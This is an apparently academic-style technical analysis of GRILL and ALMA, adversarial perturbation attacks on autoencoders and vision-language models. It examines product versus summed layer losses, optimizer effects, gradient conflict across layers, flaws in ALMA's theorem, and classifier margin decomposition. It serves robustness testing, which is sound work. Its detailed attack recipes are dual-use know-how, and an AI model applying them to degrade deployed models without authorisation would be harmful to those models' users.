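They argue that a significant gradient remains unless both terms vanish at once. If the decoder is flat, $\nabla_x\delta^*$ is close to zero but $\nabla_x\delta_\phi$ may not be, in which case the attack still has a direction. But "significant" is too strong, because the surviving term is multiplied by $\delta^*$, which is often small when the decoder is flat.

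LGR can't help when the flat layer is inside the encoder, because both gradients have to pass through it. GRILL extends the idea to any depth. A network of $n$ layers can be split into an "encoder" and a "decoder" at $n-1$ places, and GRILL adds up the LGR losses of all these splits:

$$L_{\text{GRILL}} = \delta^*\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\delta_k.$$

With $M$ for the sum of the layer deviations, the gradient is

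$$\nabla_x L_{\text{GRILL}} = M\,\nabla_x\delta^* + \delta^*\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\nabla_x\delta_k.$$

Suppose $M$ is 5 and $\delta^*$ is 0.1, and brightening a pixel raises $M$ at a rate of 1.5 and $\delta^*$ at a rate of 0.001. The gradient is then $5\times0.001 + 0.1\times1.5 = 0.155$, and the output accounts for about 3% of it. If the tester had added $\delta^*$ to $M$ instead, the output's share would have been 0.07%.

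The definition of the output depends on the model. For NVAE and DiffAE, whose decoders take a lot of compute to run, an earlier version of the paper computes the GRILL loss on the encoder only, so the factor $\delta^*$ presumably measures the latent code there. An encoder-only loss contains no information about which changes to the code the decoder would amplify. For the vision-language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, the output is the logits, and the layers are the hidden states.

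### The attack loop

The universal version of GRILL optimizes one perturbation $\rho$ over a whole set of images:

1. Fill $\rho$ with random noise much smaller than the budget $c$.
2. Take a batch of images, add $\rho$ to each, and run the clean and perturbed versions through the network while recording every layer's activations.
3. For each layer, compute the deviation for each image and add the results over the batch to get $\delta_k$. Do the same for the output to get $\delta^*$.
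4. Multiply $\delta^*$ by the sum of the $\delta_k$.
5. Backpropagate this loss to $\rho$ and take one Adam step upwards.
6. Clip every entry of $\rho$ to between $-c$ and $c$, then go on to the next batch.

The loop makes a fixed number of passes through the images and returns the last $\rho$. For a sample-specific attack, the batch is a single image. Because the distortion sometimes oscillates late in the search, it would be safer to keep the $\rho$ with the largest output deviation.

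Step 3 multiplies two batch totals, so all images share the same two factors. This helps when one image's output has not moved at all. As long as the outputs of other images in the batch have moved, that image's layer gradients get the same weight as theirs. Multiplying the deviations for each image before summing over the batch would give its layer gradients zero weight.

An earlier version of the algorithm uses rescaling instead of clipping in step 6. It multiplies the whole perturbation by a constant so that its largest entry is exactly $c$, on the grounds that universal attacks usually benefit from using the full budget. Rescaling makes the perturbation large immediately, but it slows the growth of pixels that are still below the limit. Suppose $c=0.05$, the step size is 0.0001, and one pixel is already at the limit, with updates that keep pushing it outwards. With clipping, a second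 pixel that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 500 steps. With rescaling, each step also shrinks it slightly, so it covers only 63% of the distance in 500 steps.

### A product is a sum with changing weights

For any two positive quantities $A$ and $B$,

$$\nabla(AB) = AB\left(\frac{\nabla A}{A} + \frac{\nabla B}{B}\right) = AB\,\nabla(\log A + \log B).$$

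The factor $AB$ is positive, so the gradients of the product and the sum of logarithms point in the same direction. In exact arithmetic, a sign attack takes the same steps on both.

In this form, GRILL maximizes $\log\delta^* + \log M$. Each step goes in the same direction as it would with a summed loss $\delta^* + \lambda M$ if the attacker reset $\lambda$ to $\delta^*/M$ before every step. In the numerical example above, $\lambda$ is 0.02. A summed loss with the right weight can therefore give any direction that a product loss gives. The advantage of the product loss is that the attacker doesn't have to choose the weight, which changes as the search proceeds.

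A product grows in proportion to each of its factors, so raising the output deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising the layer total from 10 to 20. If a linear decoder shrinks every change a thousandfold, $\delta^*$ and its gradient both shrink a thousandfold, and the output keeps the same influence on the direction.

The one-input network from the previous section, $h=x$ and $y=S(20(h-1))$, shows the effect of multiplying the deviations near a saturated unit. At $x=0.5$, the output deviation is about 0.00005 and its slope is 0.0009, while the layer deviation has a slope of 1, so the output would contribute little to the gradient of a plain sum. But the output deviation grows at a relative rate of 20 per unit of $x$, compared with only 2 for the layer deviation, so the output contributes ten times as much as the layer to the gradient of the product. In a network with more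 inputs, this could help the search find the layer changes that reach the output.

The product does not help a search that starts on the wrong side. From $x=-0.01$, both deviations grow as $x$ falls, so the product leads the search to the harmless end of the range, as the layer loss did.

GRILL also has the plain sum's scale problem inside $M$. If one hidden layer has much larger activations than the others, its deviation can dominate the total. The cosine distance reduces this problem because it keeps every layer's deviation between 0 and 2, whatever the size of its activations.

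### Products over all layers

Multiplying layer measurements is older than GRILL. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, wanted to build universal perturbations against classifiers without using any images. They feed the perturbation to the network as its only input and minimize

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar l_i(\rho),$$

where $\bar l_i(\rho)$ is the mean activation of layer $i$ after its ReLU. The hope is that a pattern which strongly activates every layer by itself will also disrupt the features of a real image when added to it. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replace the mean with the Euclidean length of the activations. Their loss needs no labels, so they also use it on encoder-decoder networks that estimate depth from a photograph.

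Both papers report that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum. Mopuri and Garg say this is because a product forces the activations of all layers to rise. That is slightly overstated, since doubling one layer's activation makes up for halving another's. The sum of logarithms gives a more exact explanation. Each layer's gradient is divided by that layer's own activation, so layers with large activations do not dominate layers with small ones.

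The table shows the weight each loss gives to the gradient of the output deviation and to the gradient of a single layer's deviation, after dividing out any common factor. The loss in the last row is the product of the deviations of all layers, including the output.

| Loss | Weight of $\nabla\delta^*$ | Weight of $\nabla\delta_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain layer sum | 0 | 1 |
| LGR | $1/\delta^*$ | $1/\delta_\phi$ at the latent code, 0 elsewhere |
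| GRILL | $1/\delta^*$ | $1/M$ at every layer |
| Product over all layers | $1/\delta^*$ | $1/\delta_k$ |

The product over all layers is the only combination for which the scale of each individual layer doesn't matter. However, it can give a very large weight to a layer that has barely changed, even if that tiny change is mostly rounding error.

The two papers also measure activations, whereas GRILL measures deviations. The 2018 paper has a version that uses images and maximizes the length of the activations for $x+\rho$. If a perturbation changes two units from $(5,0)$ to $(0,5)$, the length stays at 5 and this loss does not change, although the Euclidean deviation is about 7.1. Deviations are the better choice for a test on known images.

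Some of Mopuri and colleagues' practical findings may still apply to GRILL. They found that using only the convolutional layers worked better than using all layers. In networks made of residual or inception blocks, using the last layer of each block, plus any convolutional layers outside the blocks, worked about as well as also including the layers inside the blocks. GRILL includes every intermediate layer by default, so a tester with limited memory could start with the last layer of each block.

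They also noticed that many pixels soon reach the limit, after which clipping removes most of each update. When the share of pixels at the limit almost stops growing, they halve the whole perturbation, which keeps its pattern but lets the pixels change again.

### When the output gradient is exactly zero

GRILL is meant for cases where the output gradient fails to reach the pixels. If it fails completely, so that $\nabla_x\delta^*$ is zero, the gradient of the GRILL loss reduces to

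$$\nabla_x L_{\text{GRILL}} = \delta^*\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\nabla_x\delta_k.$$

This is the gradient of the plain layer sum multiplied by $\delta^*$. If $\delta^*$ is positive, a sign attack takes the same step on either loss, so multiplying by the output deviation does not change the step direction in the situation that motivates GRILL. If GRILL does better than the plain sum under sign steps, the improvement must come from points where some output gradient reaches the input.

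Adam averages over past gradients, so the factor $\delta^*$ can matter indirectly when it differs from batch to batch, as it does in a universal attack. If it is 10 for one batch and 0.1 for the next, the layer gradients of the first batch count a hundred times as much in the running average. The search then gives more weight to images whose outputs have already moved a lot, which may raise the average damage or may leave the more resistant images unaffected.

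Where the output does respond, Adam can favour a product for another reason unrelated to direction. Early in a search, the gradient of a product grows quickly as the perturbation grows. Adam divides by a long-run average of gradient sizes, which lags behind, so its steps become larger than the nominal step size. If all deviations are squared distances, the perturbation grows steadily in one direction, and the gradients are well above Adam's constant $\epsilon$, then after 300 steps Adam's step is roughly 2.3 times the nominal size for a product of two deviations and 1.6 times for a single one. With a small step size and a limited number of steps, the product could do better just because it uses up the perturbation budget sooner. Running both losses with sign steps, or until both have levelled off, would separate this effect from that of a better direction.

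The product does worse than the plain sum when $\delta^*$ is zero. In the mirror-image network $y=S(20(1-h))$, the clean output and the output at $x=0.01$ both round to 1, so $\delta^*$ and its gradient are zero. The GRILL gradient is therefore zero too, no matter how large the layer gradients are, and the attack can't move. With the layer loss alone, the attack would have moved straight to $x=1.2$, where the output changes.

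The logarithmic form offers a simple repair. A tester can maximize

$$\log(\delta^*+\tau) + \log(M+\tau)$$

with a small positive constant $\tau$. When the output has not moved, the first term has no gradient but the second still does, so the attack behaves like a layer attack until the output starts to respond. Another option is to run the plain layer sum for the first few steps and then switch.

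### The flat start of a product

Even when nothing rounds to zero, a product of deviations is very flat near the clean image. In a network with unit gains, a perturbation of size $r$ produces deviations of size $r$ at every layer. One squared distance then grows as $r^2$, with slope $2r$, while a product of two grows as $r^4$, with slope $4r^3$. For starting noise of $r=0.0001$, the slope is $2\times10^{-4}$ for the single distance and $4\times10^{-12}$ for the product.

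The product can itself have a vanishing gradient. Its slope is far below Adam's usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, so the first step is about 0.04% of its normal size. With a nominal step size of 0.0001, the steps take around 1,250 iterations to approach full size. A single squared distance allows full-size steps from the beginning.

Whether this happens in practice depends on details that papers often leave out, such as whether the code adds or averages the squared differences. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels with unit gains, every pixel value changed by 0.0001 and Adam's default $\epsilon$, the first step has these sizes:

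| Loss | Slope per pixel value | First Adam step, share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| One squared distance, averaged | $1.6\times10^{-8}$ | 62% |
| Product of two, added over pixels | $4.9\times10^{-8}$ | 83% |
| Product of two, averaged over pixels | $3.3\times10^{-16}$ | 0.000003% |

Averaging divides both factors by 12,288, so the gradient of their product shrinks by the square of that number. At a nominal step size of 0.0001, the averaged product would need about 15 million steps to leave the flat region. Averaging has little effect on a loss that uses a single distance, so a code setting that is harmless in a baseline attack can make an attack with a product loss fail.

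Unsquared Euclidean distances reduce the problem because the product of two grows only as $r^2$, like a single squared distance. Cosine distance does not, because for small changes it is proportional to the squared angle between the two activation vectors, so the product of two again grows as $r^4$.

Multiplying more factors makes the start even flatter. With $r=0.0001$, each squared distance is $10^{-8}$, and a product of six of them is $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Mopuri and Garg take the logarithm of their product to avoid values close to zero. The logarithm of $r^4$ has a slope of $4/r$, or 40,000 at the start. Mopuri and Garg also draw the starting noise from the full range that the budget allows, where a product is much less flat. At $r=0.05$, for example, the slope of $r^4$ is 0.0005.

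GRILL adds the layers before multiplying, so its loss has only two factors and cannot become that flat. But the latest version combines near-zero starting noise with clipping, which keeps the perturbation small at first. The earlier version avoided most of the problem by rescaling the noise to the full budget after the first step. A tester using the latest version can draw the starting noise from the full budget, lower $\epsilon$ or optimize the logarithm. Printing the size of the first few updates shows whether any of these changes is needed.

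### Weights from condition numbers

The first version of the attack, *ALMA* from May 2025, used the same product but gave the layers different weights. The objective was

$$L_{\text{ALMA}} = \delta^*\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k,$$

and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose the weights so that ill-conditioned layers would count less. With $N$ weighted layers, whose condition numbers are $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_N$, the rule amounts to

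$$w_k = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(1-\frac{\kappa_k}{\sum_j\kappa_j}\right).$$

The weights add up to 1. For four layers with condition numbers of 2, 3, 90 and 5, the total is 100, so the first layer gets a weight of $0.98/3 = 0.327$ and the third gets $0.10/3 = 0.033$. The rule works as intended here because only one layer is ill-conditioned.

This weighting works much less well when several layers are bad. If the condition numbers are 2, 1,000, 1,000 and 2, each good layer gets a weight of 0.333 and each bad one gets half that, 0.167. In general, if $m$ layers are equally bad and the rest have negligible condition numbers, each bad layer gets $1-1/m$ times the weight of a good one. With ten bad layers, that is 90%, so the weights are nearly equal. This is a problem for NVAE, in which several layers are severely ill-conditioned. Weights proportional to $1/\kappa_k$ would separate the layers properly.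 In the example above, each good layer would get 0.499 and each bad one 0.001.

A more basic flaw is that the rule weights each layer by its own condition number alone. The gradient of $\delta_k$ passes back through all of the first $k$ layers, so a well-conditioned layer that comes after an ill-conditioned one can have just as poor a gradient. In the example with condition numbers 2, 3, 90 and 5, the fourth layer gets a weight of 0.317, almost the same as the first, although its gradient has to pass through the third layer. Using the largest condition number among the first $k$ layers would at least account for the earlier layers. The weights also depend only on the trained model, so they stay the same even when a layer is flat for one image and steep for another.

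DiffAE's encoder is badly conditioned only in the last layer, and the rule would have given that layer a weight of almost zero. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues were concerned that this would suppress the output signal, so they set the layer's condition number to 100 by hand and scaled the weights accordingly. For example, suppose an encoder has nine layers with a condition number of 10 each and a last layer with a condition number of a million. The rule gives the last layer a weight of about 0.00001 and each of the others about 0.111. With the hand-set value of 100, the last layer gets 0.053 and each of the others 0.105.

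The stated reason for the exception doesn't follow from the objective. The factor $\delta^*$ multiplies the whole sum, so the output still influences the gradient when the last layer's weight is zero. Even so, keeping the last layer may be sensible, because changes there pass through fewer layers where they could disappear. Later versions of the attack count every layer equally in the main objective and use condition numbers only in an ablation.

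## When the losses of different layers cancel

Whatever weights the tester chooses, the gradients of different layers can point in opposite directions. Suppose the deviation of layer 3 grows when a pixel gets brighter, and that of layer 6 grows when it gets darker. If the two effects are about equally strong in the combined loss, its gradient for that pixel is close to zero, even though both layers' gradients are large. Someone looking only at the combined gradient could easily mistake this for a vanishing gradient.

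### The exact conditions

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which deals with training one network on several tasks, defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is above 90 degrees, which makes their cosine similarity negative. Full cancellation is a much stronger condition. Unless both gradients are zero, $w_1g_1 + w_2g_2$ with positive weights is zero only if they point in exactly opposite directions and $w_1\|g_1\| = w_2\|g_2\|$.

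Combining losses can also do harm when their gradients only partly conflict. Let the gradients be $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 \approx (-1.5, 2.6)$, which has length 3 and lies at 120 degrees to $g_1$. A small step along their sum, $(-0.5, 2.6)$, raises the second loss but lowers the first, because the step's first coordinate is negative. At this angle, this happens whenever $g_2$ is more than twice as long as $g_1$. If the first loss is the output deviation, the attack reduces that deviation while its combined loss goes up.

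The gradients of three or more layer losses can cancel even if no two are opposite. For example, three gradients of equal length at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, call a point Pareto stationary if some set of non-negative weights, not all zero, makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero. At such a point, no small step raises all the losses at a positive rate. The attack may still move away from it if the weights it uses don't cancel the gradients. For example, opposite gradients of lengths 3 and 1 cancel with weights of 1 and 3, but with equal weights their sum points in the direction of the longer one.

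When gradient ascent on a summed loss reaches a maximum inside the perturbation budget, the gradient of the sum is zero, so the weighted layer gradients either cancel or are all zero. Cancellation therefore doesn't mean that the optimizer has failed. However, the maximum of the sum may be far from the maximum of the output deviation, which is what the tester wants to find.

### Why a linear network prevents full cancellation

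Inside the budget, full cancellation can't happen if the network is linear between the clean and the perturbed image and the deviations are squared distances. Let $A_k$ be the Jacobian of the first $k$ layers. Then $\delta_k = \|A_k\rho\|^2$, its gradient is $2A_k^\top A_k\rho$, and

$$\rho^\top\nabla\delta_k = 2\|A_k\rho\|^2 = 2\delta_k \ge 0.$$

So no layer's gradient ever points against the perturbation itself. Making the whole perturbation larger increases every deviation that isn't zero. For the weighted sum,

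$$\rho^\top\nabla L_{\text{sum}} = 2\sum_k w_k\delta_k.$$

If the gradient of the sum were zero, the left side would be zero, so with positive weights every deviation would be zero too. The same argument applies to the GRILL product, for which the right side is four times the loss. Layer gradients can still conflict in such a network, but they can't cancel completely.

The proof fails if the network is nonlinear between the clean image and the perturbed one. A unit's activation may rise as a pixel gets brighter and then fall back to its clean value. As it falls, its deviation from the clean value shrinks while the perturbation grows, so the gradient of that deviation points against the perturbation and can cancel another layer's gradient.

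Even in a linear network, the guarantee against cancellation can fail once the perturbation reaches the maximum length the budget allows. The component that all the gradients share would only lengthen the perturbation, so it no longer helps. The remaining components are perpendicular to the perturbation and can cancel.

### Two layers on a circle

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$. Its first layer multiplies them by 2 and 1, and its second layer multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2, so the output is $(a, 2b)$. The squared deviations are

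$$\delta_1 = 4a^2+b^2, \qquad \delta^* = a^2+4b^2.$$

Suppose the budget limits the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 1. The search soon reaches the unit circle, where it can only change the angle $\theta$. With $a=\cos\theta$ and $b=\sin\theta$, the deviations become

$$\delta_1 = 1+3\cos^2\theta, \qquad \delta^* = 1+3\sin^2\theta.$$

The two losses have slopes of $-3\sin 2\theta$ and $+3\sin 2\theta$ with respect to the angle. At 45 degrees, for example, the slopes are $-3$ and $+3$. They cancel at every angle, so the unweighted sum $\delta_1+\delta^*$ is 5 everywhere on the circle. An attack on this sum keeps the direction it had when it reached the circle, and its final squared output deviation can be anywhere between 1 and 4.

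The product behaves differently, but not better on average:

$$\delta_1\delta^* = 4+\tfrac{9}{4}\sin^2 2\theta.$$

It peaks on the diagonal, where the squared output deviation is 2.5. The plain sum also averages 2.5 if its directions are random. An attack on the output deviation alone would go to $b=1$ and reach 4.

Maximizing the product can even make a good perturbation worse. At 80 degrees, $\delta^*$ is 3.91 and the product is 4.26. As the search moves from there to the diagonal, the product rises by 47% while the squared output deviation falls by 36%. This happens because maximizing the product favors balanced factors, and the most damaging perturbation here is unbalanced.

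Giving the output more influence removes the problem in this network. In the sum, the search finds the best perturbation whenever $\delta^*$ has a larger weight than $\delta_1$. In the product, the tester can raise $\delta^*$ to a power $p$. The squared output deviation at the product's peak is then $5p/(p+1)$, which is 3.33 for $p=2$ and reaches the maximum of 4 at $p=4$. But a large power brings back the dependence on the output gradient that the layer loss was meant to reduce.

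### With a limit on every pixel

Under the usual L-infinity budget, the conflict usually decides which corner the search ends in. The same network with its inputs rotated by 45 degrees (and scaled up slightly) shows how:

$$\delta_1 = 4(a+b)^2+(a-b)^2, \qquad \delta^* = (a+b)^2+4(a-b)^2.$$

The two inputs change by $a$ and $b$, each by at most $c$ in either direction. The squared output deviation is $4c^2$ at the corner $(c,c)$ and $16c^2$ at $(c,-c)$. The sum of the layers' losses is $10(a^2+b^2)$, which equals $20c^2$ at all four corners, and the product of the losses is also the same at all four.

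Sign steps on the sum or the product always go to the corner in the quadrant where the search started. With starting points spread evenly over the permitted square, half of these searches end in a good corner, compared with 80% for sign steps on the output deviation alone. All three attacks would reach a good corner with a few restarts. The combined losses don't distinguish good corners from bad ones, so the tester would need to pick the result by its output deviation.

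At the bad corner $(c,c)$, both gradients point outwards, so a tester who compares them only at the end of the search would miss the conflict. It is visible only earlier in the search. At $(0.5c, 0.1c)$, for example, the output gradient would lower $b$, while the layer gradient, which is twice as large, would raise it.

### The theorem behind ALMA

ALMA, the first version of GRILL, came with a theorem that was meant to show why combining layers gives a better attack. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues work with squared distances in the proof. They suppose that an ill-conditioned layer drives the gradient of the output loss, $\nabla\mathcal{G}$, towards zero, while the gradient of the combined loss, $\nabla\mathcal{F}$, does not vanish. From this they conclude that a step on the combined loss ends at least as close to the best perturbed image $x_a^*$:

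$$\|x_a^*-(x_a+\eta\nabla\mathcal{F})\| \le \|x_a^*-(x_a+\eta\nabla\mathcal{G})\|.$$

They make an exception for "perfect destructive interference", where the layer gradients cancel out.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If $\nabla\mathcal{G}$ is zero, the output attack stays where it is, and the inequality holds only if

$$2\,\nabla\mathcal{F}^\top(x_a^*-x_a) \ge \eta\|\nabla\mathcal{F}\|^2.$$

The combined gradient must therefore point towards $x_a^*$, and the step must not be too long. A nonzero gradient doesn't guarantee either condition. In the earlier one-input network with $h=x$ and $y=S(20(h-1))$, the combined gradient at inputs just below zero is nonzero but points away from the damaging input. No gradients cancel there, so the exception doesn't cover this case.

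The assumption that $\nabla\mathcal{F}$ survives is also doubtful. If the first layer is flat, every term of the gradient vanishes with it. A flat decoder can be enough as well. Suppose a linear decoder multiplies every change to the code by $\epsilon$. The squared output deviation is then $\epsilon^2\delta_\phi$, and the gradients are

$$\nabla\mathcal{G} = \epsilon^2\nabla\delta_\phi, \qquad \nabla(\delta_\phi\delta^*) = 2\epsilon^2\delta_\phi\nabla\delta_\phi.$$

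The gradients of the product and the output point in the same direction, and both shrink with $\epsilon^2$. As the decoder gets flatter, they vanish equally fast.

ALMA's lemma about the maximizer of the product loss contradicts the definition of a maximizer, and it also fails in the circle example. The lemma is about a decoder whose smallest singular value tends to zero, so here the second layer's gains are 0 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 2. The product on the circle is then $4b^2(4-3b^2)$, which peaks at $b^2=2/3$. The squared output deviation there is only 2.67, while the output attack can still reach 4.

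Later versions of the paper leave out the theorem but keep a verbal form of its argument, that a product's gradient remains non-negligible unless both of its terms vanish. For two deviations $A$ and $B$, the gradient is $A\nabla B + B\nabla A$, and it is zero in any of these cases:

- Both gradients are zero.
- One deviation and its gradient are both zero, whatever the other gradient is. With squared distances, this happens when the output hasn't moved at all.
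- Both deviations are positive and $\nabla A/A = -\nabla B/B$, so the relative gradients cancel.

If $A=2$ with a slope of 4 and $B=3$ with a slope of $-6$, the two terms in the slope of the product are $2\times(-6)=-12$ and $3\times4=12$. They sum to zero, so the product has zero slope even though neither term is small. The gradient is zero only when both terms are zero or they cancel each other.

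### Imbalanced gradients in classifiers

The best measurements of conflict between the terms of an attack loss come from classifiers. The margin loss is $z_{\max}-z_y$, the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, so an attack can raise it by increasing $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes defenses where the gradients of these two terms oppose each other and the larger gradient steers the attack in the wrong direction.

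In the toy example, a single input starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true logit quickly at first, but the input is still correctly classified at $+2$. Moving left raises the wrong logit, slowly at first, and the attack would succeed at $-2$. Because the true logit is steeper at the start, an attack using the margin loss moves right and fails. Using the wrong logit alone would have moved the input left, which is the correct direction.

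To avoid this, Ma and colleagues split the attack into two stages, a method they call margin decomposition. The first 20 steps of each restart use one of the two terms, alternating between restarts, and the remaining 80 steps use the full margin. They tested 17 defenses on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the attack for four of the affected defenses and, in the last row, for ordinary adversarial training.

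| Defense | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

PGD overstated the accuracy of the first four defenses by more than 20 points, and the usual checks for obfuscated gradients did not reveal this. PGD did better than a single-step attack, and it succeeded on every image when Ma and colleagues removed the perturbation budget. Neither perturbations from other models nor a gradient-free attack did better than PGD, and 100,000 random samples per image found nothing that PGD had missed. Restarts helped little, and adversarial interpolation still had 70.70% accuracy on 1,000 images after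 100 restarts of 400 steps each.

Label smoothing seems to be one cause. It trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong classes, which may flatten the gradients of their logits. When Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to ordinary training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but margin decomposition still reduced accuracy to zero. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition hardly changed (44.70% and 44.54%).

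Separating the terms accounts for only part of the improvement over PGD. Margin decomposition also starts each stage with steps of twice the budget and gradually shrinks them, whereas the PGD baseline took steps of 0.8/255. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps clearly helped. A more controlled comparison used 20 steps of PGD with the same step size for every loss. On the four affected defenses, attacking $z_{\max}$ alone succeeded more often than attacking the full margin, so the conflict between the terms did weaken the attack.

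AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than the attacks that separate the terms, so the conflict can be overcome in other ways. Part of AutoAttack's advantage comes from trying each wrong class as a target. When Ma and colleagues also tried each wrong class and combined their attacks with two from AutoAttack, the ensemble lowered accuracy by at most another 0.40 points on any of the 17 defenses.

These results show that conflict between two loss terms can make a standard attack miss more than 20 points of vulnerability, even though its gradients are neither small nor inaccurate. Both terms are logits at the same layer, so the results don't measure how often losses at different layers conflict.

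### Detecting conflict between layers

The output deviation takes the least extra computation to monitor, since the forward pass of a GRILL attack already computes it. If the combined loss keeps rising while the output deviation falls, the attack is producing larger changes at other layers but less damage at the output. In a universal attack, the tester should measure both on a fixed set of images, because differences between batches can produce the same pattern.

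Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues report that output distortion oscillates late in GRILL attacks on β-VAE and MAE. Conflict between the layers' losses could explain this, but so could changing batches or a step size that is too large near the end.

To compare directions, the tester computes the gradient of each layer's deviation with respect to the pixels and takes the cosine of each pair of gradients. This needs a separate backward pass for every layer. The pass for layer $k$ crosses only the first $k$ layers, so if 30 layers each need the same amount of computation, the total is about 15 or 16 full backward passes. Memory is a smaller concern, because 30 gradients for a 64 by 64 colour image fit into about 1.5 megabytes. Measuring a few images every 50 steps or so should be enough to spot a persistent conflict.

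A slightly negative cosine means little. Two random directions in 12,288 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, and it is negative half of the time. On the other hand, moderate cosines can hide complete cancellation if there are many layers. If $m$ gradients of equal length add up to zero, the average cosine between them is $-1/(m-1)$, which is only $-0.11$ for ten layers. A better summary for the whole set is

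$$r = \frac{\left\|\sum_k w_kg_k\right\|}{\sum_k w_k\|g_k\|}.$$

This ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. For $m$ perpendicular gradients with equal weighted lengths, it is $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.18 for 30 layers. Only values well below that level suggest cancellation. For a product loss, the weights should be those its gradient gives to each layer.

The tester also has to allow for the perturbation budget. On the diagonal of the circle, the full gradients of $\delta_1$ and $\delta^*$ have a cosine of $+0.47$ because both point outwards, but their components perpendicular to $\rho$ have a cosine of $-1$. With a Euclidean budget, the tester should subtract each gradient's component along $\rho$ once the perturbation has reached its maximum length. With a pixel limit, the simplest approach is to leave out pixels that are at their limit and that the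 combined step would push past it.

For sign attacks, a cosine can also be misleading because large entries dominate it, while every pixel moves by the same amount. Ma and colleagues measure conflict pixel by pixel. They take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which term is larger. They then add up the size of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. If the gradients are $(3,-1,2)$ and $(-1,2,1)$, the terms disagree at the first two pixels, where the sums are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 2.

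This ratio measures how one-sided the conflict is, but not how much of the gradient is in conflict. It can be 1 when two gradients nearly cancel at every pixel, and very large when they conflict at only a few. It is also a weak indicator of robustness. One of the 17 defenses, MART, had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, but its accuracy under margin decomposition was 11 points higher.

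A more direct test for an attack on the output is to ask how much of the possible output damage the combined step achieves. If $g^*$ is the gradient of the output deviation and $s$ is the sign step on the combined loss, the tester computes

$$q = \frac{s^\top g^*}{\|g^*\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the entries. A step on the output loss alone scores 1, and a negative score means that the combined step lowers the output deviation. In the pixel-limit example at $(0.5c, 0.1c)$, the score is 0.375. This test takes one additional backward pass, but it is only meaningful if the output gradient is accurate. If $g^*$ is mostly rounding error, a low score is no reason to change the attack.

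### Normalizing, reweighting and alternating

The simplest remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before adding them. In the example with $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1.5,2.6)$, the sum becomes $(0.5, 0.87)$, and a small step in that direction raises both losses. Two gradients of equal length can't outweigh each other, so a step along their sum never lowers either loss to first order.

Normalizing can make nearly opposite gradients cancel. Slopes of 3 and $-1$ add up to 2, but after normalizing they become 1 and $-1$, which add up to 0. Normalizing also gives full weight to a gradient that consists of rounding error, so the tester should drop gradients that don't match those computed in 64-bit arithmetic. With more than two layers, several layer gradients together can still outweigh the output's gradient, even after normalizing. Unlike a plain weighted sum of losses, normalizing needs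 a separate backward pass for each layer.

Reweighting the losses adds no backward passes to a run of the attack. The tester can try a few different weights on the output deviation and keep the most damaging result for each image, but each weight requires a full run.

Alternating between the losses avoids adding their gradients, and each step still needs only one backward pass. But switching at every step can make the search go back and forth when the gradients point in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues instead use one loss term for the whole first stage of a restart, which gives the search time to reach a different region.

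Alternating between the losses can also leave the search stuck. In the circle example, a first stage on the layer loss ends at $a=1$, where the squared output deviation is at its minimum of 1. The output loss has no sideways slope at exactly that point, so the second stage would not move. Adding a little noise at the switch fixes this, because the slope of the output loss then leads away from the minimum.

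### Projecting out the conflict

PCGrad, the method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If $g_i^\top g_j$ is negative, it replaces

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j.$$

The new $g_i$ is perpendicular to $g_j$, so a step along it no longer lowers the $j$th loss to first order. With several losses, PCGrad repeats this projection for each gradient against all the others in random order, leaving gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

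For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite, in which case both projected gradients are zero and the search stops. They expect random training batches to prevent this, but a sample-specific attack on a deterministic network has no such randomness. They say conflicting gradients cause trouble when their lengths are also very unequal and the curvature is high, but not on their own, since their sum is the correct gradient of the summed loss.

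With more than two losses, projecting a gradient to remove one conflict can create another. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that PCGrad, which uses this projection, is guaranteed to avoid conflict only when there are two losses. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) reports in its appendix that PCGrad depends on its random ordering in practice, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

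The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a direction that helps every loss. *A Simple General Approach to Balance Task Difficulty in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) writes its step as

$$\min_\alpha\left\|\sum_i\alpha_ig_i\right\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

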